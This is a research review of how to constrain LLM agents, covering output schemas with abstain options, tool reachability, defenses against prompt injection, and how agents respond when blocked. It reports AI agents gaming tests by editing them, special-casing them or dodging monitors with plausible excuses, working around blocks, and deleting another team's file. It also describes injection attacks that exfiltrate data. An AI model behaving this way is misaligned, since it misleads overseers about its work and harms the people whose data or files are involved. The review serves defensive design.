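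In experiments with eleven models, Nguyen and colleagues found that masking matched or improved accuracy when the prompt and expected format were the same. Some of the gains come from strict scoring. Masking raised Gemma2-9B's score on grade-school mathematics from 0% to 86.7%, but almost all of its unmasked answers failed to parse, and the scoring rejected even correct JSON inside a Markdown code block. Models could still score much lower when they reasoned inside a JSON field than when they reasoned freely before giving a formatted answer. When Llama3-8B had to join the last letters of four names, it scored 2% with its reasoning inside JSON and 71% when only the final answer had to be JSON.

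In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) counted the wrong answers that a format check would accept. Three models with fewer than 2 billion parameters each attempted 1,000 simple problems. A mask raised the share of valid outputs from 61.5% to 100%, but the share that was valid but wrong rose from 49.5% to 88.9%. The share that was valid and correct hardly changed, from 12.0% to 11.0%.

In a separate test, a 1.5-billion-parameter model turned meeting requests into calendar entries. It got 91.5% right when the prompt asked for JSON and 48.0% right when a mask blocked invalid text. Nearly all the masked errors were wrong durations, such as 180 minutes for a 30-minute meeting. Every output was already valid without the mask, so blocking only invalid text should have changed almost nothing. Something else must have differed, perhaps the prompt or the field order and spacing that the grammar allowed.

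### When the only choices are "approve" and "reject"

Suppose the office agent reviews requests to share a customer's file, and its output must fit this schema:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "decision": { "enum": ["approve", "reject"] }
  },
  "required": ["decision"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

A schema permits only "approve" or "reject", and some requests arrive without the customer's consent form. Without the schema, the agent would say that it can't decide for 90% of these requests, approve 6% and reject 4%. If the mask preserves the ratio between the two permitted answers, the agent approves 60% of these requests. The program that uses the agent's output receives the same "approve" whether the agent was confident or forced to choose.

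Some instructions for handling missing information are worse. When a required field has a fixed list of values, *SO-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for extracting information from images, instructs models to use the first one if they can't find the value and the schema has no default. Under that rule, the office agent would approve every request that lacked the information to decide.

The missing piece is an *abstain action*, an allowed way to stop, refuse or ask for help. The simplest repair is a third value:

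```json
"decision": { "enum": ["approve", "reject", "needs_review"] }
```

Another option is to let the agent return a different object, such as `{"refusal": "No consent form attached"}`, in place of the decision. This is more convenient when a schema has many required fields, because one refusal covers them all. In both cases, the receiving program has to handle the new answer. If it shares the file whenever the decision isn't "reject", it will also share the file when the decision is "needs_review". If the schema asks for the agent's reasons, that field should come before the decision so that the agent can use them when deciding.

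An abstain action also gives a penalty something to work with. Suppose a correct decision earns 1 point, a wrong one costs 10, and asking for review earns nothing. If the agent is right with probability $p$, deciding is worthwhile only when

$$p - 10(1-p) > 0$$

which requires $p$ to be above about 91%. With only "approve" and "reject", the agent has to decide even when $p$ is 50%, and a larger penalty can't teach it to hold back.

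### Do models use the option to abstain?

Usman (2026), in *PhantomFill*, asked thirteen models about public reaction to a social media post. The models could see that the post had 12,400 likes and 870 replies, but not what any reply said, so they could only describe people's opinions by inventing them. The models answered in prose, in JSON that allowed "insufficient_evidence" or an empty value, and in JSON that required a concrete answer. The table shows how often they invented a description of people's opinions, usually over 40 runs.

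| Model | Prose | JSON with a way to abstain | JSON without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Eight other open-weight models | 65–100% | 92–100% | 100% |

GPT-5.5's results are the clearest evidence that a schema can cause a model to invent answers, and that an option to abstain can prevent it. In the strictest format, Haiku and Opus mostly avoided inventing answers by breaking the format. Haiku replied in prose all 40 times, and Opus broke the format in 39 of 53 runs. They could do this because the schema was only an instruction in the prompt, whereas a mask enforcing it would have blocked these refusals too.

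Usman also tested five open-weight models with a mask that permitted abstaining. In 200 runs, they abstained 12 times on the level of controversy but never on the overall sentiment, the main themes or the sample reaction. Usman interprets this as the models not abstaining where it would mean giving up an answer. But an option to abstain only lets a model express doubt it already has. The same five models had invented answers in 82% to 100% of their prose replies, so they would probably have done so in any format.

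Whether a model invents a value also depends on the type of field. In a second test, the models had to summarize support calls without transcripts. GPT-5.5 had to choose the customer's mood from a fixed list and invented one in all 20 runs. It never invented a customer quotation, because that field accepted any text, so it could write that none was available. Opus returned a JSON object of its own design, with the status "insufficient_data" and a reason. When Usman supplied the transcripts, GPT-5.5 and the three Claude models filled in every required field correctly, so they weren't simply being cautious.

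Telling models not to guess worked less well than giving them an abstain option. In an earlier version of the social media test, an instruction not to infer people's opinions cut invented answers from 39% to 4% when models answered in prose. When they had to fill in required JSON fields, the same instruction made no difference for four of six models, including GPT-5.5, though Usman ran only ten trials per model. Phi-4 did stop inventing answers, but only by leaving every field null, which broke the schema.

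## Does removing a tool remove what it could do?

Unlike a schema, which restricts what an agent can write, a tool list restricts what it can do. Removing a tool from the list stops the agent from calling it, but the remaining tools may still produce the same result in combination. To rule out that result, a designer has to work out everything the agent can reach with the remaining tools, and usually has to restrict more than which tools it can call.

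### Working out what an agent can reach

A *reachable effect* is an outcome the agent can bring about by some sequence of allowed actions. To list these effects, start with what the agent holds, apply every allowed tool for which it has the inputs, add the results, and repeat until nothing new appears:

$$E_{k+1} = E_k \cup \{\text{results of every tool whose inputs are all in } E_k\}$$

Here $E_0$ is what the agent holds at the start. The set at which the process stops growing is the *closure*.

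Suppose the company removes the office agent's email tool. The agent can still read customer records, write files to shared folders, and run a tool that copies one of those folders to a partner company.

| Round | Tool | New effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read a record | The agent has a customer's record |
| 2 | Write a file | The record is in the partner folder |
| 3 | Sync the folder | The partner has the record |
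| 4 | None | Nothing new |

With email, the record could have left the company in round 2, so removing email only added a step.

The company could instead limit where the agent writes. If the write tool can't write to the partner folder, the sync tool has no record to send, but the agent can't share a price list with the partner either. Or the company could label the record "customer data", have every file made from it inherit the label, and have the sync tool block labeled files. The agent could then still share the price list. The designer has to recompute the closure after any such change. For example, limiting the write tool achieves nothing if the agent also has a tool that moves files between folders.

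Some effects need several inputs together. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) describes a travel agent that needs a flight booking, a hotel booking and an insurance quote before it can offer a bundle. For the same reason, two harmless tool lists can be harmful when combined. An agent that can only read records and write files can't get the records to the partner, and neither can an agent that can only sync the folder, but an agent with all three tools can.

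The closure treats everything the agent gains as permanent, although real tools also delete files, and some agent software adds and removes tools during a task. *Reconfigurable Action Theories* (Ji, 2026) models such changes exactly. For finite models, checking one proposed step takes polynomial time, but deciding whether any sequence of steps reaches a goal is PSPACE-complete, and no known method solves every such problem in polynomial time. Ignoring losses keeps the closure quick to compute. The closure may then include outcomes the agent could never reach, but it won't miss any that the tool descriptions allow.

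### Levels of restriction

The idea that a program should have only the access its job requires is much older than language models. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (Madatha, 2026) traces it to Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 design principles for secure computers, which include "least privilege", and to Dennis and Van Horn's 1966 work. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (2026) builds on both. Its agents hold unforgeable tokens that each permit one tool with certain arguments for a limited time. Separate rules state which tool may follow which.

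Few developers seem to write such limits down. Madatha examined 6,145 agent configuration files from public code repositories and found that under 1% declared any permission limits, compared with 33% of automated build workflows. Madatha calls this figure only indicative because the program that read the files was fragile.

A designer can restrict the office agent at several levels, each of which leaves something open:

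| Level | Example rule | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Tool names | No send function | The same result through other tools |
| Arguments | Write only to internal folders | A permitted call at the wrong time, or a later move to another folder |
| Sequences | No syncing after copying a record | Routes that the rule's author didn't think of |
| Data flow | No syncing of anything made from a record | Facts the agent infers, and flows the software can't see |
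| Operating-system isolation | No network access except to the partner | Customer data sent to the partner |

*ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) measured what some of these levels add, using 285 unauthorized tool calls from banking tasks and from tasks in which an attacker had tampered with the agent's memory. A check on tool names alone let through 254 of them. Checking that sensitive arguments, such as a payee, came from the right source reduced this to 231. Checking that the call came at the right stage of the task reduced it to 118, and limiting the number of uses reduced it to 5. All 227 legitimate calls passed at every level. The last two drops are large partly because the researchers added wrong-stage and repeated calls to the test. In the five remaining cases, the user's own request gave the attacker's account as that of a "new landlord", so the payee passed the source check.

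Permissions can also stay active when they are no longer needed. *Lingering Authority* (2026) tested six cases in which a coding agent tried to use an old permission for a forbidden write. A system that left permissions active allowed all six writes, while one that revoked them allowed none.

### Filtering the tool list

Uppala (2026), in *Prompts Don't Protect*, tested restricting tools by name, using a proxy between the agent and its tools. The proxy shows the agent only the tools its role permits, and checks again when the agent makes a call in case the model names a tool not on its list.

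Uppala wrote 200 tasks in which the agent had no permission to use the most relevant tool. In one, an analytics agent receives a message, supposedly from the chief financial officer, demanding an urgent $5,000 refund. Uppala tested the models under three conditions. They saw between 71 and 182 tools with no guidance, the same tools plus a prompt that listed the permitted ones and forbade the rest, or only the permitted tools. The table shows how often they chose an unauthorized tool.

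| Model | All tools, no guidance | All tools, rules in prompt | Permitted tools only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

The zeros follow from the design, because the proxy never offers an unauthorized tool and rejects any call to one. Only the second column shows disobedience, because in the first the models hadn't been told which tools were off limits. Uppala tried only one prompt for the second column.

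The software also forced the models to call a tool every time, so they could not abstain. In a follow-up, Uppala made calling a tool optional and gave the models 100 requests that no permitted tool could fulfill. With only the prompt, Haiku made no call 99% of the time, so the forced choice may explain much of its 11.5%. Llama called a tool 87% of the time with the prompt and 71% with the filter, though the filtered calls, while unhelpful, went only to permitted tools.

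On ordinary requests, the proxy never blocked an authorized call. Compared with the prompt, it raised Llama's success rate from 78% to 82% but lowered Qwen's from 61% to 49%. Uppala attributes such differences to the change in which tools each model could see.

The guarantee holds only if the tool registry and the agent's credentials are trustworthy. It does not cover an agent that passes its task to another agent with broader permissions. It also covers only which tools the agent calls, so an agent with a permitted payment tool can still pay the wrong account.

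### Why a shell undoes a list of names

Many coding agents have a *shell*, a tool that runs almost any command on a computer. *Reachability, Not Observation* (2026) sorts the 43 tools visible at the start of one coding agent's session into ten classes of effect. The shell alone can produce five of these classes, so the agent could still produce them if a designer removed every other tool that does. Blocking a tool that starts a second agent with the same tools doesn't shrink the set of effects the agent can produce either. The classification is rough, since the agent itself made it from the tools' descriptions.

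A shell also makes it hard to write rules about sequences of commands. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an agent may upload a status report to an outside site but not the company's inventory. The agent uploads the report, copies the inventory over the report file, and uploads that file again. The two upload commands are identical, but the second is forbidden because it sends the inventory.

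If the agent uses typed file tools, such as a copy function that takes a source and a destination, the log shows where each file came from. A rule can then forbid uploading anything copied from the inventory. With a general shell, the log shows only the text of each command. A rule against `cp data/servers.csv scratch/report.txt` misses `cat data/servers.csv > scratch/report.txt`, which has the same effect.

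Even with typed tools, a rule that works from the log must spell out every route. If there are $m$ ways to copy a file, covering chains of up to $k$ copies takes

$$m + m^2 + \cdots + m^k$$

patterns. With three ways to copy and chains of up to five copies, that is 363 patterns, and a sixth copy evades them all. Isolation by the operating system doesn't solve this problem by itself. In the same example, a sandbox that restricts folders and websites allows all three steps, because it can't connect the upload to the inventory.

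Tether, a system built by Sistla and colleagues, uses labels instead. Every copy of the inventory inherits its label, so one rule covers them all. To find out what a shell command does, Tether runs it in a disposable layer over the file system and records its requests to the operating system. It saves the changes and releases network traffic only if the policy allows them. If a program reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats the data as copied, even if the two files are unrelated.

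On recorded coding-agent sessions, Tether stopped all 344 attacks within its scope and blocked 4.7% of 1,590 harmless sessions. A language-model monitor stopped 91.6% of the attacks and blocked 9.7% of the harmless sessions. When its instructions included Tether's policy, the monitor stopped 89.2% of the attacks and blocked 3.5% of the harmless sessions. The comparison favors Tether because Sistla and colleagues refined its policy on benchmark sessions. They also left out sessions with untracked activity, such as database queries, and attacks that data-flow rules can't detect, such as sabotaging code in a file the agent may edit.

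### Separating the plan from the data

*Prompt injection* is an attack that hides instructions in text the agent will read. Debenedetti and colleagues introduced a defense called CaMeL in 2025. As Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) explain in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, it divides the agent between two models. A privileged model sees the user's request, but none of the untrusted data, and writes a program of tool calls. A quarantined model reads the untrusted data but has no tools. If the user asks the office agent to send Tom a summary of today's complaints, the program might be:

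```python
complaints = read_mail(topic="complaints", date="today")
summary = quarantined_model("Summarize these", complaints)
send(to="tom", body=summary)
```

A malicious email can distort the summary, but it can't add another `send` to the program.

Injected text could still change the recipient if the program looked up the address in an email. CaMeL therefore also tracks data flow. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), a custom interpreter records where each value came from and checks a policy before every tool call. The policy might forbid sending private data to anyone without permission to read it.

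The protection can fail when agents call each other. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system with a coordinator, a database agent and a messaging agent, each protected by CaMeL but without data-flow policies. The user asked the system to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack. An instruction hidden in the database ended up in the summary, which the coordinator included in its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent's privileged model treated the whole request as coming from its user, so it also emailed the applicants' data to the attacker.

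The remedy was passing data between agents separately from instructions. On a benchmark of such systems, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% of the time when CaMeL protected each agent individually, and never with the separate channel. Peters-Gill and colleagues report that the separate channel reduces the share of tasks completed, but only modestly with the strongest models.

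### When the plan depends on the data

CaMeL's privileged model has to write its program before the data is read. That works for a request to send Tom a summary, but not for a request to do whatever the caterer asks for in an email. Least privilege is also hard to apply to the second request, because the permissions it needs depend on the email's contents.

*Trident* (2026) tests this problem on 45 tasks, and in nearly all of them part of the plan depends on the data. With GPT-4.1, CaMeL completed only 116 of 1,215 runs, some with attacks and some without. In 574 runs, its policy denied a call that contained nothing from the attacker, because the call depended on untrusted data. In another 377, the quarantined model failed to extract the information the program needed.

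The system that *Trident* proposes gives the planning model limited information about the email. The planner can't read the text, but it can ask another model questions with a fixed list of answers. It might ask whether the email contains an invoice and which of three approved vendors sent it. Together, the answers carry

$$\log_2 2 + \log_2 3 \approx 2.58 \text{ bits}$$

so nothing the attacker writes can produce more than six combinations. An administrator can cap the total number of bits. However, a typical run used 19 to 26 bits for such answers, enough for at least 500,000 combinations, and the caps were too high to have any effect in the main tests. The protection came mainly from hiding the text, enforcing a policy and asking the user.

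A third model writes that policy from the user's request, before the email is read. In the caterer example, the policy allows one payment of at most $5,000 to an account in the company's own vendor records, so an email with "new bank details" can't redirect the payment. The user can approve exceptions, but only within limits the administrator set in advance.

ToolFence also turns the user's request into a list of permitted calls, but when the agent needs a call that isn't on the list, a separate model decides whether to add it. This requires less of the user's attention but more trust in a model's judgment.

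Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026), in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, describe an "out-of-band" system that puts a proxy between the agent and a database. The data's owner sets the rules, which the agent's developer can tighten but never loosen. The proxy can also edit results before the agent sees them. For example, it can let the office agent open a customer's record but remove the medical details first, so the agent has less to leak.

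### Limits that are too tight or too loose

According to prediction 4, an agent should do less useful work if its allowed set is described too narrowly, as the robots with cautious safe sets did. The table compares agents with and without each system.

| System and model | Tasks completed, without → with | Attacks or violations, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, GPT-4.1 | 82.5% → 42.3% | 34.1% → 0.0% |
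| Trident, GPT-4.1 | 82.5% → 68.0% | 34.1% → 0.1% |
| CaMeL, Qwen3-max | 66.3% → 43.1% | 21.2% → 0.0% |
| ToolFence, Qwen3-max | 66.3% → 64.3% | 21.2% → 0.0% |
| Out-of-band proxy, four models | 79.1% → 60.9% | 57.6% → 0.2% |

The first four rows are results on AgentDojo, a benchmark of everyday agent tasks, and their task completion figures come only from runs without an attack. Trident's figures assume the user approves every request. In the last row, a violation means protected data reached the agent or its answer, or the agent made a forbidden change.

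These systems also make agents slower or more expensive to run. In tests by Li and colleagues, agents took about 13 times as long with CaMeL as with no defense, and 1.6 times as long with ToolFence. An AgentDojo run using GPT-4.1 cost about 12 cents with Trident and 1 cent with no defense.

The loss in the last row overstates the problem because in 12 of the 71 tasks, the proxy was supposed to deny or delay the request, but the test still counted the request as work to complete. The agents fulfilled none of these requests. They fulfilled 72% of requests when the proxy altered the exchange and 90% when it changed nothing. By the main grader's count, the share of runs in which the work was both useful and safe rose from 22% to 59%.

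The clearest evidence for the prediction comes from a version of ToolFence that couldn't add permissions during a task. When tested under attack on another benchmark, it completed 35.8% of tasks, compared with 44.3% for the full system and 40.1% for an agent with no defense. Attacks succeeded about 5% of the time against both versions of ToolFence, so the stricter limit reduced task completion with almost no gain in safety.

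Data labels can also become too restrictive by spreading, which computer scientists call *label creep*. Once the office agent reads a confidential record, every later decision might depend on it. If every later message therefore inherits the record's label, the agent can no longer send a supplier an unrelated question. Tether had a similar problem when agents searched every file on a computer. The search opened secret files, so Tether treated them as read and blocked the agent's later actions. Reads of sensitive files caused 17 of Tether's 74 wrongly blocked sessions.

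Some of the lost work comes from the models' own mistakes rather than from rules that are too tight. A review of 48 failed Trident runs found that the models made mistakes in 45 of them, such as choosing the wrong record or stopping early. Only one run failed because it needed text the system had hidden, though planning without reading the text may have made some of the models' mistakes more likely.

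Limits can also be too loose. ToolFence let through 29% of attacks on a benchmark where attackers spread their instructions over many records, compared with 76% for an undefended agent. Li and colleagues explain that such attacks can make a malicious action look necessary, so the reviewing model may grant permissions that are too broad.

Agents can reveal data that no tool gave them. In 4 of 1,065 runs with the out-of-band proxy, the answer contained a protected email address that the agent had worked out from a person's name and the usual format of the organization's addresses. In another run, an agent searched a hidden email field for parts of names and used the number of matches to learn about the addresses. Millstone and colleagues suggest rounding the match counts or limiting how many searches an agent can make, but neither would stop an agent from guessing an address from a name it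 is allowed to see.

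## What do agents do when the direct route is blocked?

According to prediction 3, an agent that can't take a forbidden action will put its effort into allowed actions that lead to the same outcome. In tests on coding tasks, agents blocked from one way of cheating still used others, but giving them a way to stop and ask for help sharply reduced cheating in some models. When a tool is broken, the designer does want the agent to find another route, and agents are often bad at this.

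### What a substitute is worth

An agent's incentive to use a substitute should grow with the limit's shadow price, which is the extra reward the agent would earn if the limit were loosened by one unit. Suppose the office agent earns 10 points for the first customer record that reaches a partner company, 9 for the second, and so on down to 1 for the tenth. Emailing a record carries no penalty, but copying one through a shared folder takes extra steps, which deducts 2.5 points.

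If the company lets the agent email only four records, a fifth record would earn 6 more points, so the shadow price is 6. The agent scores higher if it sends the fifth through eighth records through the folder, which earns it 6 + 5 + 4 + 3 = 18 points and loses it 10. It stops there because the ninth record would earn only 2.

| Records the agent may email | Shadow price without the folder | Gain from using the folder | Records that reach the partner |
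|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | 8 | 18 | 8 |
| 0 | 10 | 32 | 8 |

Tightening the limit from four emails to none quadruples the gain from the folder and doesn't keep a single extra record inside the company.

The folder also hides the agent's incentive to get past the limit. Once the agent can use the folder, permission to email one more record saves it only the 2.5 points it would lose by copying that record, so the shadow price is 2.5 in every row. A designer can't tell from a low shadow price whether the agent has no use for the forbidden action or has found an easy way around the limit.

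A penalty on the outcome applies to both routes. If the agent loses 10.5 points for every record that reaches the partner, and the grader detects every transfer, no record is worth sending. If the grader detects every email but only half of the folder copies, the agent loses an average of 2.5 + 5.25 = 7.75 points per copy, so it still sends the three records worth 10, 9 and 8. Penalizing the outcome therefore shifts the agent's effort toward routes the grader misses, just as blocking a route shifts it toward those the designer left open.

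### Coding tasks that only a cheat can pass

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) consists of coding tasks that an honest agent cannot pass. It takes tasks from two established benchmarks and changes the automated tests to contradict the written description. In the "one-off" version, a single test requires the wrong value, such as 3 where the description implies 2. In the "conflicting" version, the tests require two incompatible results. The instructions tell agents to follow the description and not to edit the tests, so any agent that passes has cheated.

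The harder set contains 349 tasks in each version. They come from SWE-bench, a benchmark in which agents fix problems in real software projects. By default, agents could read and edit the test files. On the conflicting tasks, GPT-5 cheated 54% of the time, Claude Opus 4.1 50% and o3 49%. On the one-off tasks, GPT-5 cheated 76% of the time.

The agents cheated in four ways: editing the tests, writing code that recognized a particular test and returned the answer needed to pass it, writing code that counted how often the test had called it and changed its answer accordingly, and creating objects that evaluated as equal to whatever the test compared them with. Editing the tests made up more than 79% of the cheating by the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder on the conflicting tasks. GPT-5 and o3 varied their methods more, and each method made up more than 14% of their cheating.

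Agents cheated more often on tasks whose original versions were easier. An agent may have to understand the code before it can cheat, so this fits the idea that agents use a substitute when doing so takes little effort.

### Closing off one way to cheat

Zhong and colleagues then made the tests read-only by undoing any edits before scoring the run. This worked especially well for Opus 4.1, which had cheated mainly by editing the tests, but it did not eliminate other ways of cheating. Completely hiding the tests cut successful cheating to nearly zero, but it also lowered the agents' scores on the original, solvable tasks. Read-only access restored those scores.

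Cheating that remains after a block doesn't prove that agents switched methods, because some of them would have used the other methods anyway. At least 42% of GPT-5's cheating involved something other than editing tests, so blocking edits would have left a cheating rate of roughly 23% or more even if no run had switched. The same calculation gives at most about 10% for Opus 4.1. To measure switching, an experimenter would have to compare how often agents use each remaining method before and after the block.

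The easier set, 103 programming puzzles from the LiveCodeBench benchmark, shows more directly that blocking one action can do little to prevent cheating. In the basic setup, agents submitted a function and had no tools, so they could not edit the test file. Even when the prompt told them to implement the function as described and not to modify the tests, GPT-5 and o3 cheated in other ways on more than 85% of the conflicting puzzles.

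A stricter prompt told agents to stop if a test was flawed, explain the flaw, and not shape their code to pass it. GPT-5's cheating rate fell to 1% and o3's to 33%. The instruction applies to any code shaped to fit a faulty test, whatever method the agent uses to produce it. The effect was much smaller on the SWE-bench tasks, where replacing a looser prompt with a strict one lowered GPT-5's rate from 66% to 54% and Opus 4.1's from 55% to 50%.

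### Giving the agent a way to stop

The strict prompt instructed agents to stop, but after each failed submission the software running them reported which tests had failed and had them continue for a fixed number of turns. Allowing several submissions instead of one raised the average success rate on solvable SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83% and the average cheating rate on conflicting tasks from 33% to 38%.

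Zhong and colleagues then let agents end a run immediately by submitting a fixed phrase that asked for human intervention. GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting tasks fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, with relatively little loss of performance on solvable tasks. The option had much less effect on Opus 4.1.

This is an abstain action, like the "needs_review" value in the office agent's schema. Each block makes one detour harder, while a good way to stop gives the agent an alternative to all of them. But the result for Opus 4.1 suggests the model also has to be inclined to use the option. A designer who relies on it should test it with their specific model and make sure training doesn't score a justified request for help as a failure.

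### Routes that a grader misses

To penalize every kind of cheating, a developer needs a grader that recognizes it. Zhong and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 look for cheating in records of the agents' work. The two models caught 86% to 89% of it on the puzzles but only 42% to 65% on the SWE-bench tasks. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025), which also used problems from LiveCodeBench, found that a language-model judge was highly effective at detecting unambiguous cheating.

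In some of the cases the monitor missed, the agent gave a plausible excuse. In one, Opus 4.1 had to make database software use new setting names in place of outdated ones. A faulty test passed only if the outdated name took priority, so the agent wrote the code that way, and the monitor accepted its explanation that this was for "backward compatibility".

If a grader catches 42% of cheating, the penalty must be about 2.4 times the gain from cheating to cancel that gain on average. This assumes that every cheat is equally likely to be caught, but training against such a grader would probably favor the cheats with the best excuses. The grader almost never catches those, so a larger penalty would not help much.

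Catching a cheat may not stop it from spreading when agents can see each other's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six models and more than 20,000 agents. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, and 34% did so after seeing one rejected by an AI reviewer. Agents that see rejected work can therefore learn cheats they might not have found themselves, and a designer could reduce this risk by removing rejected cheats from the shared record.

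### How often current models cheat

The models in ImpossibleBench are now old, but Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers 20 models as of December 2026 and measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. For example, one agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using.

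The table shows eight of the models. The figures for the Claude models, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a news report on the tracker.

| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
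| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

These rates aren't comparable with those from ImpossibleBench, where an agent could pass only by cheating, but the pattern has changed. Zhong and colleagues found that stronger models generally cheated more, whereas two of the strongest models now available, Fable 5.2 and Astra, are among those that cheat least. Low rates on one set of tasks don't rule out cheating elsewhere. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports cheating in all of AISI's capability evaluations.

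### Newer evidence of switching

The tracker measures how often agents cheat, not whether they change methods when blocked. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) comes closer to measuring that, testing 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. A prompt that listed forbidden behaviors and warned of automatic failure reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, although four models cheated more when they received the warning. The remaining cheating shifted from searching the web for answers toward probing the systems that ran the test.

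This looks like substitution, but the mix would also change if the warning discouraged web searches more than probing. The limit was also only an instruction, so agents could still search the web. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) allows more precise study of such effects by planting detectable exploits in ordinary computer tasks. Software can then count how often agents use them, including exploits that the prompt didn't cover.

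Two reports also describe agents trying to get around actual blocks. According to MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), the developers of the Qwen models blocked certain actions on the code-sharing site GitHub, and agents tried other commands to get around the block. Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that its models sometimes worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Neither report gives a rate that a designer could use to predict how often another agent would do the same.

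Blocks can still prevent a lot of cheating. In *What recent agent incidents and our own experiment show*, Dang told five models to cheat and found that one fixed rule, applied when the agent called a tool, reduced successful cheats by roughly 79%. Dang presents this as evidence for enforcing security outside the model. Because the models were told to cheat, the experiment tests how well the rule stops agents that are trying to get around it, but not how often agents would try without that instruction.

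### When the designer wants another route

Suppose the office agent's calendar tool fails, and the agent pleases its user by finding the meeting time in an email instead. Several experiments study this kind of replanning, in which a tool is missing but no rule forbids the result.

In *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?*, Yang, Yu and Desell (2026) took away two coding agents' usual tools for reading, searching and editing files, leaving them only one tool, which ran Python and shell commands. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Codex CLI, running GPT-5.5, each attempted 93 computation tasks and 100 SWE-bench tasks three times.

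The table compares the restricted agents with the cheaper of two setups that had more tools.

| Agent and task | Change in success rate (percentage points) | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, computation | 0.0 | −24.6% |
| Codex CLI, computation | +2.5 | −6.7% |
| Claude Code, SWE-bench | −1.7 | +14.4% |
| Codex CLI, SWE-bench | +0.3 | −19.9% |

None of the changes in success rate was statistically significant, nor was the 6.7% saving or the 14.4% increase. On the SWE-bench tasks, Claude Code produced about 40% more output, partly because it had to write a script for every edit. Codex CLI saved money partly by combining several operations in one script.

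The researchers could not switch off Codex's editing tool, so they told Codex not to use it. They audited its SWE-bench runs and found 4 uses of the tool with this instruction and 344 without the instruction. Codex was much more obedient here than the cheating tests might suggest, but it had nothing to gain from disobeying because it could make the same edits with code. In the terms of the office example, the limit had a shadow price close to zero.

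The remaining tool included a shell, so the agents could do essentially the same work without most of their named tools. Older models seem to have depended more on specialized tools. Yang and colleagues cite an earlier study, SWE-agent, in which such tools raised the success rate by 10.7 percentage points over a plain shell.

Agents adapt less well when they have to find a new sequence of specialized tools. *CostBench* (Qian, Su and colleagues, 2025) gave every tool in a travel-planning test a price and measured how often agents found the cheapest sequence. Banning a tool partway through and telling the agents reduced this rate by roughly 5 to 10 percentage points for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Changing the prices without telling them reduced it by around 20 points for GPT-5 and almost 40 for Gemini. The bans changed the best plan more, but the agents had to notice a price change before they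 could respond to it.

Removing tools that combined several steps had a less consistent effect. Qian and colleagues suggest that the shorter tool list left fewer plans to compare, which made the best one easier to find. A restriction can therefore help or hinder an agent's legitimate work.

*PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 327 retail tasks that required finding suitable tools among 1,665. In some runs, the software replaced tools the agent needed with ones that failed or did something else, but it always left at least one sequence of tools that worked. GPT-5.4 completed 51.9% of the tasks without these blocks and around 30% when only one working sequence remained. When the remaining sequence was the longest one, it completed 11.4%.

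Silent failures did the most damage. In one example, a tool returned the word "tuna" instead of the status of a refund. Agents sometimes passed such values on to later tools instead of looking for another route. Forcing them to keep exploring after a wrong answer raised most models' success rates by less than 5 points. In failed runs with blocked tools, agents had already found a tool that could have helped before 71% of the calls that made no progress.

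An agent that replans poorly may also be worse at getting around a safety limit, but designers can't rely on that weakness because developers have good reason to train agents to recover from broken tools. The same skill helps an agent find another route to a forbidden outcome, so the training would have to include cases where the agent should stop.

The agent also needs to know whether it was blocked by a malfunction or a prohibition. Suppose the email tool rejects a message with a customer file attached. If the error reads "server unavailable", putting the file in a folder the recipient can open may be helpful. If it reads "customer data may not leave the company", doing so could be a leak. A tool that returns only "failed" leaves the agent to guess, and one that falsely reports the message as sent gives it no reason to stop or ask.
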